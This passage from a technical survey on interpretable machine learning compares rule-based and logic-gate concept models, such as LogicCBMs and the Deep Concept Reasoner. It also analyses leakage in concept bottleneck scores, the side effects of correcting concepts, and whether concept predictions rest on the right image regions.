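A linear formula can sometimes produce the same labels as a rule. If concepts are either present or absent, "T + A − O is greater than 1.5" is true for exactly the emails that meet the rule's condition, although readers would have to try the combinations to see this. But no linear formula can express "one or the other but not both". *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of arctic foxes, whose fur is either white or brown. If each color alone puts the total above the threshold, and having neither leaves it below, then having both can't bring it back down. Counting, however, is easier to express with a linear formula than with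 rules. "At least three of these six concepts" is a simple sum with a threshold, but it takes 20 rules of three conditions each.

### One set of rules for all inputs

Researchers can train a neural network on concepts and extract rules from it afterwards. According to Vemuri and colleagues, logic explained networks work this way, producing their explanations from a truth table of the trained network's outputs in which each concept is either present or absent. We can do the same by hand for the linear email formula. Its truth table has three combinations with a fraud probability above one half: T alone, A alone, and T and A together without O. The extracted rule is therefore "(T or A) and not O".

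The extracted rule can disagree with the model it came from when scores are intermediate. An email with scores of 0.6 for T, 0.1 for A and 0.4 for O counts as having only T, so the rule labels it fraudulent. The formula gives a logit of −0.65 and a fraud probability of about 0.34. Rudin's objection to explanations of finished models therefore applies to the extracted rule.

Neural logic networks avoid this problem by making the rules the model. In the version by Perreault and colleagues, one layer computes "and", the next computes "or", and training adjusts a weight w between −1 and 1 for each possible condition. In the "and" layer, a concept with score c contributes the factor

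1 − w(1 − c) if w is positive, or 1 − |w|c if w is negative.

A weight of 1 makes the concept necessary, −1 makes its absence necessary, and 0 removes it from the rule. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 for T, A and O again give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Trained weights such as 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15 are hard to interpret, so after training an algorithm rounds each weight to −1, 0 or 1, choosing the value that fits the training data better, and removes conditions that don't help. Each rule also has an estimate of how often its label is correct when the rule applies. For the email rule, an estimate of 95% would lower the output from 0.648 to about 0.62.

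Perreault and colleagues compared their networks with two other systems on tabular data. The Rule-based Representation Learner learns similar rules but computes the label from a weighted sum of them. Optimal decision diagrams generalize decision trees. The table lists F1 scores, followed by the average numbers of rules and of conditions per rule.

| Dataset | Neural logic network | Rule-based Representation Learner | Optimal decision diagram |
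|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 (8 rules of 3) | 1.00 (314 of 2.0) | 0.84 (30 of 4.9) |
| Kidney disease | 0.98 (7 of 2.5) | 0.99 (35 of 1.1) | 0.98 (3 of 1.7) |
| Income | 0.65 (69 of 22.5) | 0.80 (2,855 of 4.0) | 0.60 (6 of 2.6) |
| Balance scale | 0.54 (72 of 5.1) | 0.79 (169 of 1.3) | 0.53 (23 of 4.9) |

For tic-tac-toe, the neural logic network found exactly the eight lines that win the game. The Rule-based Representation Learner was just as accurate but used more than 300 rules, too many for a person to learn the game from. Neither of the systems without a weighted sum did well on the balance scale, which requires multiplying weight by distance on each side and comparing the results. A person can state that principle in one sentence, but writing it with only "and", "or" and "not" takes a long formula.

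The length of a rule set limits what people can check. Yuan and colleagues suggest that more than about ten rules can already be daunting, and 69 rules with more than 20 conditions each are far beyond that. Readers can still check the rule that applied to their own case, but they will have trouble noticing that another rule contradicts it or that no rule covers some group of cases.

Even a short and accurate set of rules can contain a bad one. Perreault and colleagues merged and pruned five networks to obtain four rules that correctly classify all 400 patients in the kidney dataset. One of them is "if the patient has diabetes, then chronic kidney disease". Diabetes is only a risk factor for the disease, so the rule would misdiagnose many patients outside the dataset. Perreault and colleagues warn against treating the rules as exact and present them as suggestions for experts to investigate.

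Training can also produce different rules from the same data. In one preliminary run, the network learned that X wins at tic-tac-toe if a diagonal contains no O, rather than if the diagonal is full of Xs. Both versions were perfectly accurate on the finished games in the dataset. Each rule correctly describes its own model, but Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that users could draw different lessons from them.

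### Logic gates between concepts and labels

LogicCBMs apply logic to concepts that a neural network has learned to recognize in images. Vemuri and colleagues insert a layer of logic gates between the concept scores and a linear formula. Each gate takes two concepts and can compute any of the 16 logical operations on two inputs, such as "and", "or", "implies" and "one but not both". Each operation has a fuzzy version, so training can adjust how much weight a gate gives it. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for LogicCBMs, a plain bottleneck with a linear formula, and a bottleneck with a small neural network in place of the formula.

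| Dataset | Linear formula | Small neural network | LogicCBM | Number of gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 75.2 | 72.6 | 81.1 | 250 |
| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 60 |
| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | 55.4 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 600 |

Combining concepts clearly helps on two of the three datasets. When Vemuri and colleagues allowed only eight simple operations, accuracy on CUB fell to 63.3%. On artificial images whose classes followed known logical rules, the gates recovered those rules exactly.

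For birds, however, a reader has much more to check than a few rules. Each gate has only two concepts, but the score for each species is a weighted sum over all 250 gates. Some gates are also easy to misread. One that contributes to the ringed kingfisher's score computes "a spotted wing pattern implies black upper parts". In logic, an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so this gate is fully active for every bird without spotted wings.

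The operation a gate displays can also change from one image to the next, because the gate multiplies each operation's result by its weight and outputs the largest product. Suppose a gate gives a weight of 0.6 to "and" and 0.4 to "one but not both". With concept scores of 0.9 and 0.8, "and" has the larger product, at 0.43 compared with 0.10. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, "one but not both" has the larger product, at 0.33 compared with 0.05. A gate computes a single fixed operation only if training has given that operation nearly all the weight.

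Two further results cast doubt on whether the gates show how named concepts belong together. First, choosing the pairs of concepts at random worked as well as learning them. Vemuri and colleagues suggest that there are enough gates that some will be useful to the later linear formula. A displayed combination may therefore be one of many that would have worked equally well. Second, when they made concept errors count ten times as much in training, accuracy on CUB fell from 81.6% to 47.2%. The model may need concept scores that training has adapted to the labels, in which case its gates combine something other than the named concepts. The heavier penalty may instead have made training put too little weight on predicting the labels.

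Vemuri and colleagues also trained a LogicCBM and a logic explained network on the annotated concepts for CUB, without images. The LogicCBM classified 64% of the birds correctly, and the logic explained network 51%. They note that the logic explained network was designed for a different purpose, so the comparison is limited.

### A new rule for every input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a separate rule for each input. It uses the vectors of a concept embedding model only to build the rule, then evaluates the rule on the displayed concept scores.

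For each label, one small network reads a concept's vector and outputs the concept's relevance r, between 0 and 1. Another network decides whether the concept should appear as it is or with "not" in front. Let ℓ be the concept's score in the first case and one minus the score in the second. With Gödel logic, the truth of the rule is

min over all concepts of max(1 − r, ℓ)

An irrelevant concept has r = 0, so its term is 1 and can't lower the minimum. If the networks produce the rule "T and A and not O" for the phishing email, the terms are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rule has a truth of 0.8. If they set r = 0 for A, the rule becomes "T and not O", with a truth of 0.9.

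Barbiero and colleagues tested the system on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition in advance. The rules it generated for 10,000 training examples included all 100 correct combinations, such as "a 9 and an 8 make 17", and one wrong one, "a 3 and a 6 make 8", which occurred only once and was easy to find. Because the individual digits were unlabeled, the researchers had to work out which concept stood for which digit.

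Rules averaged one to three conditions on most of the other tasks, but 13.6 for predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, where a decision tree averaged 4.8. Barbiero and colleagues argue that an overly complex rule may reflect the reader's limits rather than a machine error, particularly if the available concepts are poorly suited to the task. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't make the rule easier to check.

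The more serious difficulty is that the displayed rule doesn't explain why the networks wrote it. Suppose two emails both score 0.9 for T, 0.8 for A and 0.1 for O. For one, the networks write "fraudulent if T and A and not O", which has a truth of 0.8. For the other, they write "fraudulent if O", which has a truth of 0.1. The model evaluates both rules correctly on the displayed scores, yet the emails get different labels because their vectors differ. If the vectors contain information about the sender's address, for example, the networks could detect fraud from the address and write whichever rule gives the right label.

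Barbiero and colleagues' results show that the choice of rule can contain information about the label. Some of their tasks were designed so that the concept scores contain less information about the label than the vectors do. On these tasks, the Deep Concept Reasoner beat readable models that received only the scores by up to 25% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates the labels. The advantage has to come from the vectors, which can affect the label only through the choice of rule. The networks that write the rules therefore let information bypass the displayed scores, even though the last step uses only those scores.

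Barbiero and colleagues argue that the system still gives users full knowledge of how concepts lead to the label, because it explicitly executes the rule. This is correct for a single input as long as the rule stays the same, since a user who changes a concept's score can recompute the rule's truth value. But if changing the score also changes the concept's vector, as it does in a concept embedding model, the networks may generate a different rule.

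They also found that the rules were stable. When they changed inputs slightly without changing the predicted label, the explanations stayed the same on three of four datasets, whereas LIME's changed on all four. This is reassuring for near-identical emails, but the test doesn't cover emails that have the same scores and are otherwise very different.

Their other answer is to join all the rules written for a label with "or", which gives a single formula for the whole model. They acknowledge that this formula is an approximation and may not match the model's exact reasoning, but it offers a way to look for a bypass. If a combination such as "T and A and not O" satisfies the formulas for both "fraudulent" and "legitimate", something other than the three concepts must be deciding between the labels. Developers can also limit the networks' freedom by storing a fixed set of rules and having the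 model choose among them by attention.

A correct rule can still produce a wrong label if the encoder's scores are wrong, for example if it scores an imitation of office prose as real office prose.

### Labels that do not come from the rule

Some systems display a rule but compute the label another way. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) presents a classifier for restaurant reviews with concepts such as food, service and noise. Its rule layer is modeled on the Deep Concept Reasoner, but a separate layer computes the final label from the concept embeddings and the language model's features for the whole text. The table shows how often the rule and the final output were correct with four language models, and how accurate each language model was without the concepts and rules.

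| Language model | Without concepts and rules | Final output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| RoBERTa | 71.2% | 71.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-2 | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| LSTM | 47.5% | 47.2% | 38.1% |

Yang defends the separation as a way to keep the accuracy of a black box while providing an explicit derivation for most cases. On this view, the 3.9-percentage-point gap for BERT suggests that the concepts can't fully explain some of the labels.

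Similar accuracy doesn't show that the rule explains the output, as this defense assumes, because two classifiers can be right about equally often and still disagree on many reviews. With accuracies of 65.4% and 69.3%, the rule and the output could disagree on as few as 4% of the reviews or as many as 65%. Even where they agree, the rule didn't produce the label. The output doesn't need the rule. When Yang trained the BERT version without the part of the loss that makes the rules accurate, the rules were right for only 19.6% of the reviews, but the final output was still right for 69.6%.

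The rule's connection to the displayed concepts is also doubtful. In the formula Yang gives, the rule's truth depends on each concept's relevance and on whether the concept counts for or against the label. Both come from the embeddings, and the formula doesn't include the concept's own score. The Deep Concept Reasoner's formula does include the score, so a reader can recompute its result from the displayed values.

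Yang could make the rule faithful by using its output as the label, but this would lower performance with BERT by about four percentage points. Alternatively, the system could show the rule only when it agrees with the final output and tell the reader when it doesn't. Even when they agree, though, the rule would still be a separate prediction rather than the reason for the model's output.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes a better case for letting information bypass the concepts when the concept list is incomplete. Experts using its system, CREAM, draw a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each label, and CREAM removes all other connections between them. An optional side-channel supplies information that the concepts lack. Training discourages the model from relying on this channel, and a separate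 measure estimates how much predictions depend on it.

Kalampalikis and colleagues report that a model with the side-channel is about as accurate as a black box, even when concepts are missing. The label can still depend on information the reader doesn't see, but developers can measure this dependence and leave the channel out if the dependence is too strong. The graph is less specific than a rule. For clothing, for instance, it shows that the concept "tops" can affect the score for "T-shirt" and that the season can't, but not whether the model combines the permitted concepts with "and", "or" or a weighted sum.

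## Extra information hidden in concept scores

Even when a label depends only on the displayed concept scores, a score can contain more than its name tells the reader. Suppose two emails both demand a reply by the end of the day, one from the reader's bank and the other from a forger. The concept encoder scores time pressure (T) at 0.91 for the bank's email and 0.97 for the forger's. A person would read both scores the same way, as "there is a deadline". But suppose the label predictor has learned this formula, leaving the other concepts aside:

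logit = 50T − 47

The forger's email gets a logit of 1.5 and a fraud probability of 0.82, while the bank's gets −1.5 and 0.18. Both labels are right, but the gap between the urgency scores identifies the sender and has nothing to do with urgency. This extra information is called leakage. If the reader corrects the bank's urgency score to its true value of 1, the email's fraud probability rises to 0.95.

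Joint training can produce such a gap because it barely raises the concept loss. With the usual loss for a concept that is present, −ln(score), lowering the bank's score from 0.97 to 0.91 adds only 0.06. If the label predictor couldn't tell the emails apart, its best choice would be to give both a probability of 0.5, with a label loss of 0.69 each. The gap reduces that to 0.20 each. The weight λ on concept accuracy would have to exceed about 15 before the gap stopped lowering the total loss.

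Sequential training can have the same result by accident. If the bank always words its deadlines mildly, its deadline scores may cluster around 0.91 even though the encoder has learned only to detect deadlines, and the label predictor can learn to use that cluster. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn to associate 0.91 with the bank.

Leakage in a plain bottleneck is different from a bypass. Anyone with the formula and the exact scores can recompute both labels in the example, although nothing about deadlines explains why a score of 0.91 should mean "legitimate". With a bypass, two emails can have identical scores and still get different labels. A concept embedding model can have both problems. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "leakage" more broadly, to include information that reaches the label through unnamed side variables.

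### Defining and measuring leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i the model's representation of it, and Y the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the task from leakage between concepts.

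Task leakage: I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)

Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)

Suppose every email in a collection contains a deadline and half are fraudulent. The true value of T is always "present", so it provides 0 bits of information about the label. If the score for T is 0.97 for every fraudulent email and 0.91 for every legitimate one, the score provides 1 bit, which is enough to determine the label. Leakage between concepts would occur if the score for T were slightly higher whenever the email also asked the reader to open an attachment. Parisini and colleagues note that this kind of leakage may help a model correct its own errors, since the label predictor could recover a missed attachment request from the score for T.

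*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of task leakage in a real model. The paper's classifier sorts news articles with photographs into sports, technology, music and food. Early in training, its scores for "athletic performance" were highest for sports, as they should be. But the scores for the other three subjects also formed separate clusters, although there is no reason for food articles to differ from technology articles in athletic performance.

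Comparing one concept at a time can miss leakage. A score may lose information about its concept while gaining information about the sender, and the two changes can cancel out. Two scores may also reveal the label only in combination, for example if their last digits match in fraudulent emails and differ in legitimate ones. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid both problems by considering all the concepts together. They ask how much the exact scores ĉ add once the rounded, present-or-absent values c are known:

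I(y;ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ,c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. This measure can't detect leakage in the rounded values themselves. All these quantities are hard to compute for continuous scores, so researchers have to estimate them.

### Accurate labels from irrelevant concepts

Leakage is clearest when a model is given concepts that cannot help it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) considered a model that must tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5". None of the images include either digit, so the true values of both concepts are the same for every image and cannot help separate odd from even. Yet continuous scores predicted the answer better than rounded values did. For instance, a 9 that looks a little like a 4 might get a slightly higher score for "4" than a 0 does.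 Mahinpei and colleagues recommend using this difference as a diagnostic, because if continuous scores predict better, the concept list may be wrong for the task.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the idea with artificial data whose concepts are uninformative by design. It reports high accuracy with continuous scores, but accuracy near 0.5, the level of guessing, once the scores were rounded.

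*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage by training models on shuffled concept labels. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should drop to chance, which is 0.10 for ten kinds of object and 0.01 for a hundred. The paper's own model and a bottleneck with rounded values stayed at or near chance. A model that represents correlations between concepts reached 0.050 on the hundred-class task, so it leaked slightly. A label-free bottleneck, which needs no concept labels from people, was almost as accurate as it was without shuffling. A second test used models trained on the correct labels and replaced all their predicted concepts with true values. This raised the accuracy of the other models but sharply lowered that of the label-free one. Its label predictor evidently relied on something that the true values don't contain.

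### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the label predictor independently, on the true concept values. Parisini and colleagues consider such a model free of leakage by definition, while Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounded values may leak too. Both can be right, because the rounded values can contain extra information that the label predictor has not learned to use. Suppose the encoder misses deadlines more often in the bank's emails than in the forger's. The rounded value "absent" is then some evidence that an email came from the bank. A label predictor trained on the encoder's output can learn to use that evidence, but one trained on the true values will not have learned to.

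Rounding concept scores and training independently both reduce accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained the main variants on CUB. A jointly trained bottleneck with continuous scores reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for their black box. Rounding lowered the bottleneck's accuracy to 65.0%, independent training to 63.9%, and both together to 64.4%. Rounding also discards uncertainty about the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tries to recover some of it by running the encoder repeatedly with random parts switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the predictions. Accuracy stayed low where the concepts were uninformative and rose on tasks where uncertainty about a concept matters.

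In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed two additions to rounded bottlenecks, which Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. One is a side channel of extra present-or-absent variables for the information that the concepts lack. Its drawback is that this information reaches the prediction without going through the concepts. The other addition predicts the concepts one after another, each depending on the earlier ones, so the model can use their correlations without encoding them in decimals. When Galliamov and colleagues trained a model that predicts concepts this way, it reached 76.1% on CUB, well above the other rounded bottlenecks. This method is slow because the model has to predict the concepts in sequence and draw many samples to work out how one correction affects the rest.

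Galliamov and colleagues instead add a penalty to training. Their objective rewards concept scores for predicting the label and penalizes them for containing other information about the input:

maximize I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

X is the input, Z the encoder's internal vector, C the concept scores, and β the strength of the penalty. On CUB, one version of the penalty raised the accuracy of the jointly trained continuous model from 70.8% to 72.7% and reduced its "oracle impurity", a measure of excess information about other concepts, from 4.69 to 2.01. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily over a series of corrections, whereas the original model's accuracy dipped partway through. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the penalty made little difference and slightly reduced the accuracy of some models.

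These results provide little evidence about task leakage, because impurity measures leakage between concepts. The objective also rewards information about the label, and the gap between 0.91 and 0.97 provides such information, so the penalty could leave it in place. It is also unclear why the method works. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary bottlenecks retained less information about the input than the penalized ones, even though the penalty should reduce that information. They suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard useful information along with the rest.

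Moreau and colleagues penalize task leakage directly. For each concept, they estimate how much more the score reveals about the label than the concept's annotated value does, and add the square of this difference to the loss. A label predictor that is too simple for the task can also cause leakage, because joint training then shifts part of the label prediction into the encoder. They therefore replace each concept's single weight in the label formula with a curve, so that a concept's contribution can level off at high scores. In the news classifier, the penalty cut measured task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The scores for "athletic performance" became nearly the same across food, music and technology articles.

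The loss in accuracy was larger on a harder task. With 15 bird species, the penalized model reached 79.3%, compared with 66.2% for independent training and 91.3% for the black box. The annotated values in these experiments came largely from programs that compare texts and images with the concept's name, not from people. If the annotations contain extra information about the label, the penalty does not apply to it.

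### Accuracy that depends on wrong concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, examined precision, which they define as the share of the concepts a model uses that are actually present. In one experiment on CUB, they let the label predictor use only concepts whose scores exceeded a threshold, and retrained it for each threshold.

| Threshold | Correct labels | Concepts left out per image | Precision |
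|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 99.2% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 93.6% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 79.3% | 75.8% | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 81.3% | 20.1% | 0.13 |

Precision is bound to fall as the threshold drops, because more of the admitted concepts are absent. More strikingly, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.001 raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, all from scores that a person would read as "absent". Some of this gain may be legitimate, since a score of 0.3 for black wings is weak evidence of black wings. A contribution from a score of 0.002 is harder to defend, and a reader could not follow it anyway.

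Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ greatly in precision. A bottleneck whose encoder had learned from annotated attributes labeled 77.5% of the birds correctly, with a precision of 0.54. Another, which took its scores from CLIP, labeled 76.4% correctly, but its precision was only 0.18, meaning that more than four fifths of the concepts it displayed as reasons were not in the annotations for the photograph.

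Panousis and Marcos combine precision P, accuracy A and sparsity S (the share of concepts left out) into a single measure:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any of its parts is low. The model trained on annotations scores 0.72 and the CLIP model 0.38. Low Clarity is only indirect evidence of leakage, because a concept can also be wrong through ordinary error. But a label predictor that gets the right species from wrong concepts must be using something other than the concepts' meaning. Calculating Clarity requires correct concept annotations for each image, which most datasets lack.

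Fifty people also saw photographs with the displayed concepts and rated how likely the model was to be right. Across eight models, the average rating correlated with Clarity at 0.97 and with precision alone at 0.94, so the combined measure added little. These ratings measure trust, not whether people could tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that most researchers are wrong to treat leakage as a defect to remove. He started from the premise that concept lists are usually incomplete. In his notation, a list is complete if I(Y;X | C) is about zero, meaning that the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. Lists rarely meet this condition, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. Generating the lists automatically doesn't solve the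 problem, since models that use them still tend to perform worse than black boxes.

He then argues that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete concept list loses too much accuracy to be practical. Marcou and colleagues report figures for complete lists and for lists cut to 22 bird concepts and 9 animal concepts. The last row shows a linear classifier that receives the true concept values.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 |
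|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Rounded bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| True concept values | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

As predicted, the rounded bottleneck matches the black box when the concept list is complete and falls far behind when it isn't. For the animals, the missing concepts clearly cause the gap, because even perfect knowledge of the nine concepts gives only 76.2%. The birds are a weaker example, because the true values of the 22 concepts would beat the black box by 20 points. The bottleneck falls behind there mainly because it predicts some of them wrongly. An error matters less with 112 overlapping concepts than with 22, because more of the other concepts can make up for it. Better concept detection might recover much of the loss without any leakage.

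The last premise is that leakage can coexist with working interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄_i that corrections change and a remainder R_i that they leave alone, and if two conditions hold:

Sufficiency: I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C)

Localization: I(Y;C̄_i | R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i | C_−i)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i", and R stands for all the remainders together. Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain whatever the concept list lacks. Localization requires a concept's contribution to the label to be in the part that corrections change. For the email, the sender's identity would have to be in the remainder, where correcting T could not erase it. Using the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 to identify the sender fails this test because the correction overwrites the only number that carries that information.

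To encourage benign leakage, he adds a training term, L_int, which is the label loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Assuming that interventions are already localized, he proves that minimizing this term maximizes I(Y;R | C) and so leads to sufficiency. His explanation for localization is a hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a corrected concept in place is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere.

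His main experiment adds 500 unnamed numbers to a bottleneck with 22 bird concepts. Trained with L_int, this model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and detected the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts improved its accuracy, but had not done so in comparable models trained without L_int. Marcou and colleagues found the same effect in their own model. With 500 unnamed variables, correcting concepts left accuracy almost unchanged when training didn't include a term like L_int. When it did, corrections worked about as well as they did with 20 variables.

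Critics object that a user can no longer reconstruct the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, because even one without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This reply seems to confuse explaining why the bank's email is legitimate with explaining why the model labeled it legitimate. If the sender isn't on a strict bottleneck's list, the listed concepts can't explain why the email is legitimate. But they fully explain the model's output, because a reader can see that the label follows from them and not from the sender. When the label depends on 500 unnamed numbers, the reader can't explain either the email's legitimacy or the model's output.

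He also argues that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics say how to measure it, and that common measures show no loss. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the leaky model with those in the independently trained one. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 between two independently trained models with different random seeds. Without L_int, only 2.01 matched. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the independently trained one. It doesn't show how much those concepts matter, since hundreds of small weights on unnamed numbers can together outweigh five large ones. The critics' claim can also be tested, by giving people the displayed scores and their weights and measuring how often they can work out the label.

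His stronger argument is a practical one. When the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage explains its predictions at best as well as a leaky one and is much less accurate, so he sees no reason to prefer it. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants correct labels and a way to improve them. Someone who has to give a refused loan applicant the actual reasons has reason to prefer a strict bottleneck, because the concepts it displays fully account for its label.

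### Correct corrections that make the label worse

The claim that interventions still work needs qualification, according to a paper from October 2026 that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, point out that L_int considers only the case in which someone has corrected every concept. People usually correct a few. The paper defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the change in average label loss:

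η(S) = (loss after correcting S) − (loss before any correction)

A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse. For example, suppose the logit is 2T + u, where u is an unnamed number. The encoder tends to score the bank's deadlines too low, giving them a T of 0.3, and training has adjusted u to −1.5 for these emails. The logit is −0.9, which correctly means "legitimate". If a reader notices the deadline and sets T to 1, the logit rises to 0.5 and the label changes to "fraudulent", because training had fitted u to the encoder's mistaken score.

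Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy localization exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet correcting its concepts can still raise the expected squared error by any chosen amount. The proof shows only that such harm is possible, so they also measured how often it occurs in practice.

They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and trained three models on each list. They then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it reduced the loss by 0.0019, as intended, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was still higher at some point than before the first correction. The harm was greater for lists that left out more of the relevant information.

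The third model had an additional training term, L_mono, which penalizes any single correction that increases the loss. Adding L_mono reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average worst increase within an order from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three models. L_int made the concept scores somewhat less accurate, and adding L_mono recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

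The remaining increases are small, but they are averages over many photographs, so the error on a single photograph could still be large. A complete concept list would not remove the problem entirely, because correcting one of two related concepts can create a combination absent from the label predictor's training data, such as a bird with a black breast and white underparts. Verghese and colleagues also corrected concepts in random order, whereas a person would probably start with the scores that look most wrong. They leave the effect of such choices to future work.

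## Whether concepts are read from the evidence a person would use

A concept score is grounded when it depends on the evidence a person would use to judge that concept. For "striped chest", that evidence is the stripes. A bird's head is often enough to identify its species, so if birds of that species have striped chests, a concept encoder that uses only the head can give accurate but ungrounded scores across many photos, even when a branch hides the chest.

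This problem differs from leakage because an ungrounded score need not contain any extra information. Suppose an encoder scores "striped chest" without looking at the chest, rounds its scores to 0 or 1, and is right every time. Its output is identical to that of an encoder that does look at the chest. The two differ only when the usual pattern breaks, such as on a young bird that has no stripes yet. Text classifiers can have the same problem. If nearly all the training emails with a deadline also begin with "Dear customer", the encoder can score time pressure (T) from the greeting and still be right about almost every email.

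Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* that relying on these correlations can make concept predictions accurate but makes the explanation untrustworthy. An ornithologist who sees only the head also knows what the chest probably looks like, but in the bird example the inference makes the explanation circular. The encoder recognizes the species from the head and infers a striped chest, and the model then presents the striped chest as a reason for the species. Readers will think the model checked the chest and will be more confident in the label than they should be.

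### Early findings and tests of locality

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made saliency maps for single concepts in concept bottleneck models trained on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, on photographs where the models predicted the concept correctly.

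They also trained bottlenecks for knee x-rays with one concept at a time. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor that received the concept's true value. A single score in a joint model therefore contained much more information than the concept itself. Independently trained models mostly lost this advantage, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79, but their saliency maps for birds were no better. Preventing the label predictor from using leaked information evidently doesn't make the encoder rely on the right part of the image. The maps are weak evidence by themselves, though, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods were unsuited to the task.

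Removing part of the picture is a more direct test. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe a concept bottleneck model that gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one bird. When they removed the bird's head from the photograph, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

In a larger comparison, Huang and colleagues drew a fixed-size box around the peak of each concept's saliency map and checked whether it contained the right body part. It did in 12% to 26% of cases for standard bottlenecks, depending on the image network, and in 42% to 71% for their own model, which scores concepts from small regions instead of an average over the whole image. Their model's species accuracy was similar or better. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the standard bottlenecks' maps came from a separate saliency method, while the new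 model's came from its own calculation. However, removing the relevant body part also made the new model's concept predictions much less accurate, as expected if they depend on that part.

Raman and colleagues call a model local if its score for a concept depends only on the part of the input needed to judge that concept. On CUB, covering the relevant body part changed a standard bottleneck's concept scores by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. Covering the tail in one photograph did not change the predicted tail color. The scores of a concept embedding model (CEM) changed by only 0.035 and 0.034. For photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the standard bottleneck showed a larger difference, with changes of 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

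Correlated concepts can't be the whole explanation. Raman and colleagues also made simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, chosen independently so that no shape gave a clue about another. A seven-layer network recognized every shape. Covering a shape changed its score by 0.50 on average, while covering a different shape changed it by only 0.05, so the network mostly used the right evidence. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging changes to pixels away from a shape, they could move that shape's score from one extreme to the other. Such images wouldn't occur by accident, but they show that training on independent concepts, even to perfect accuracy, doesn't confine a network to the right region.

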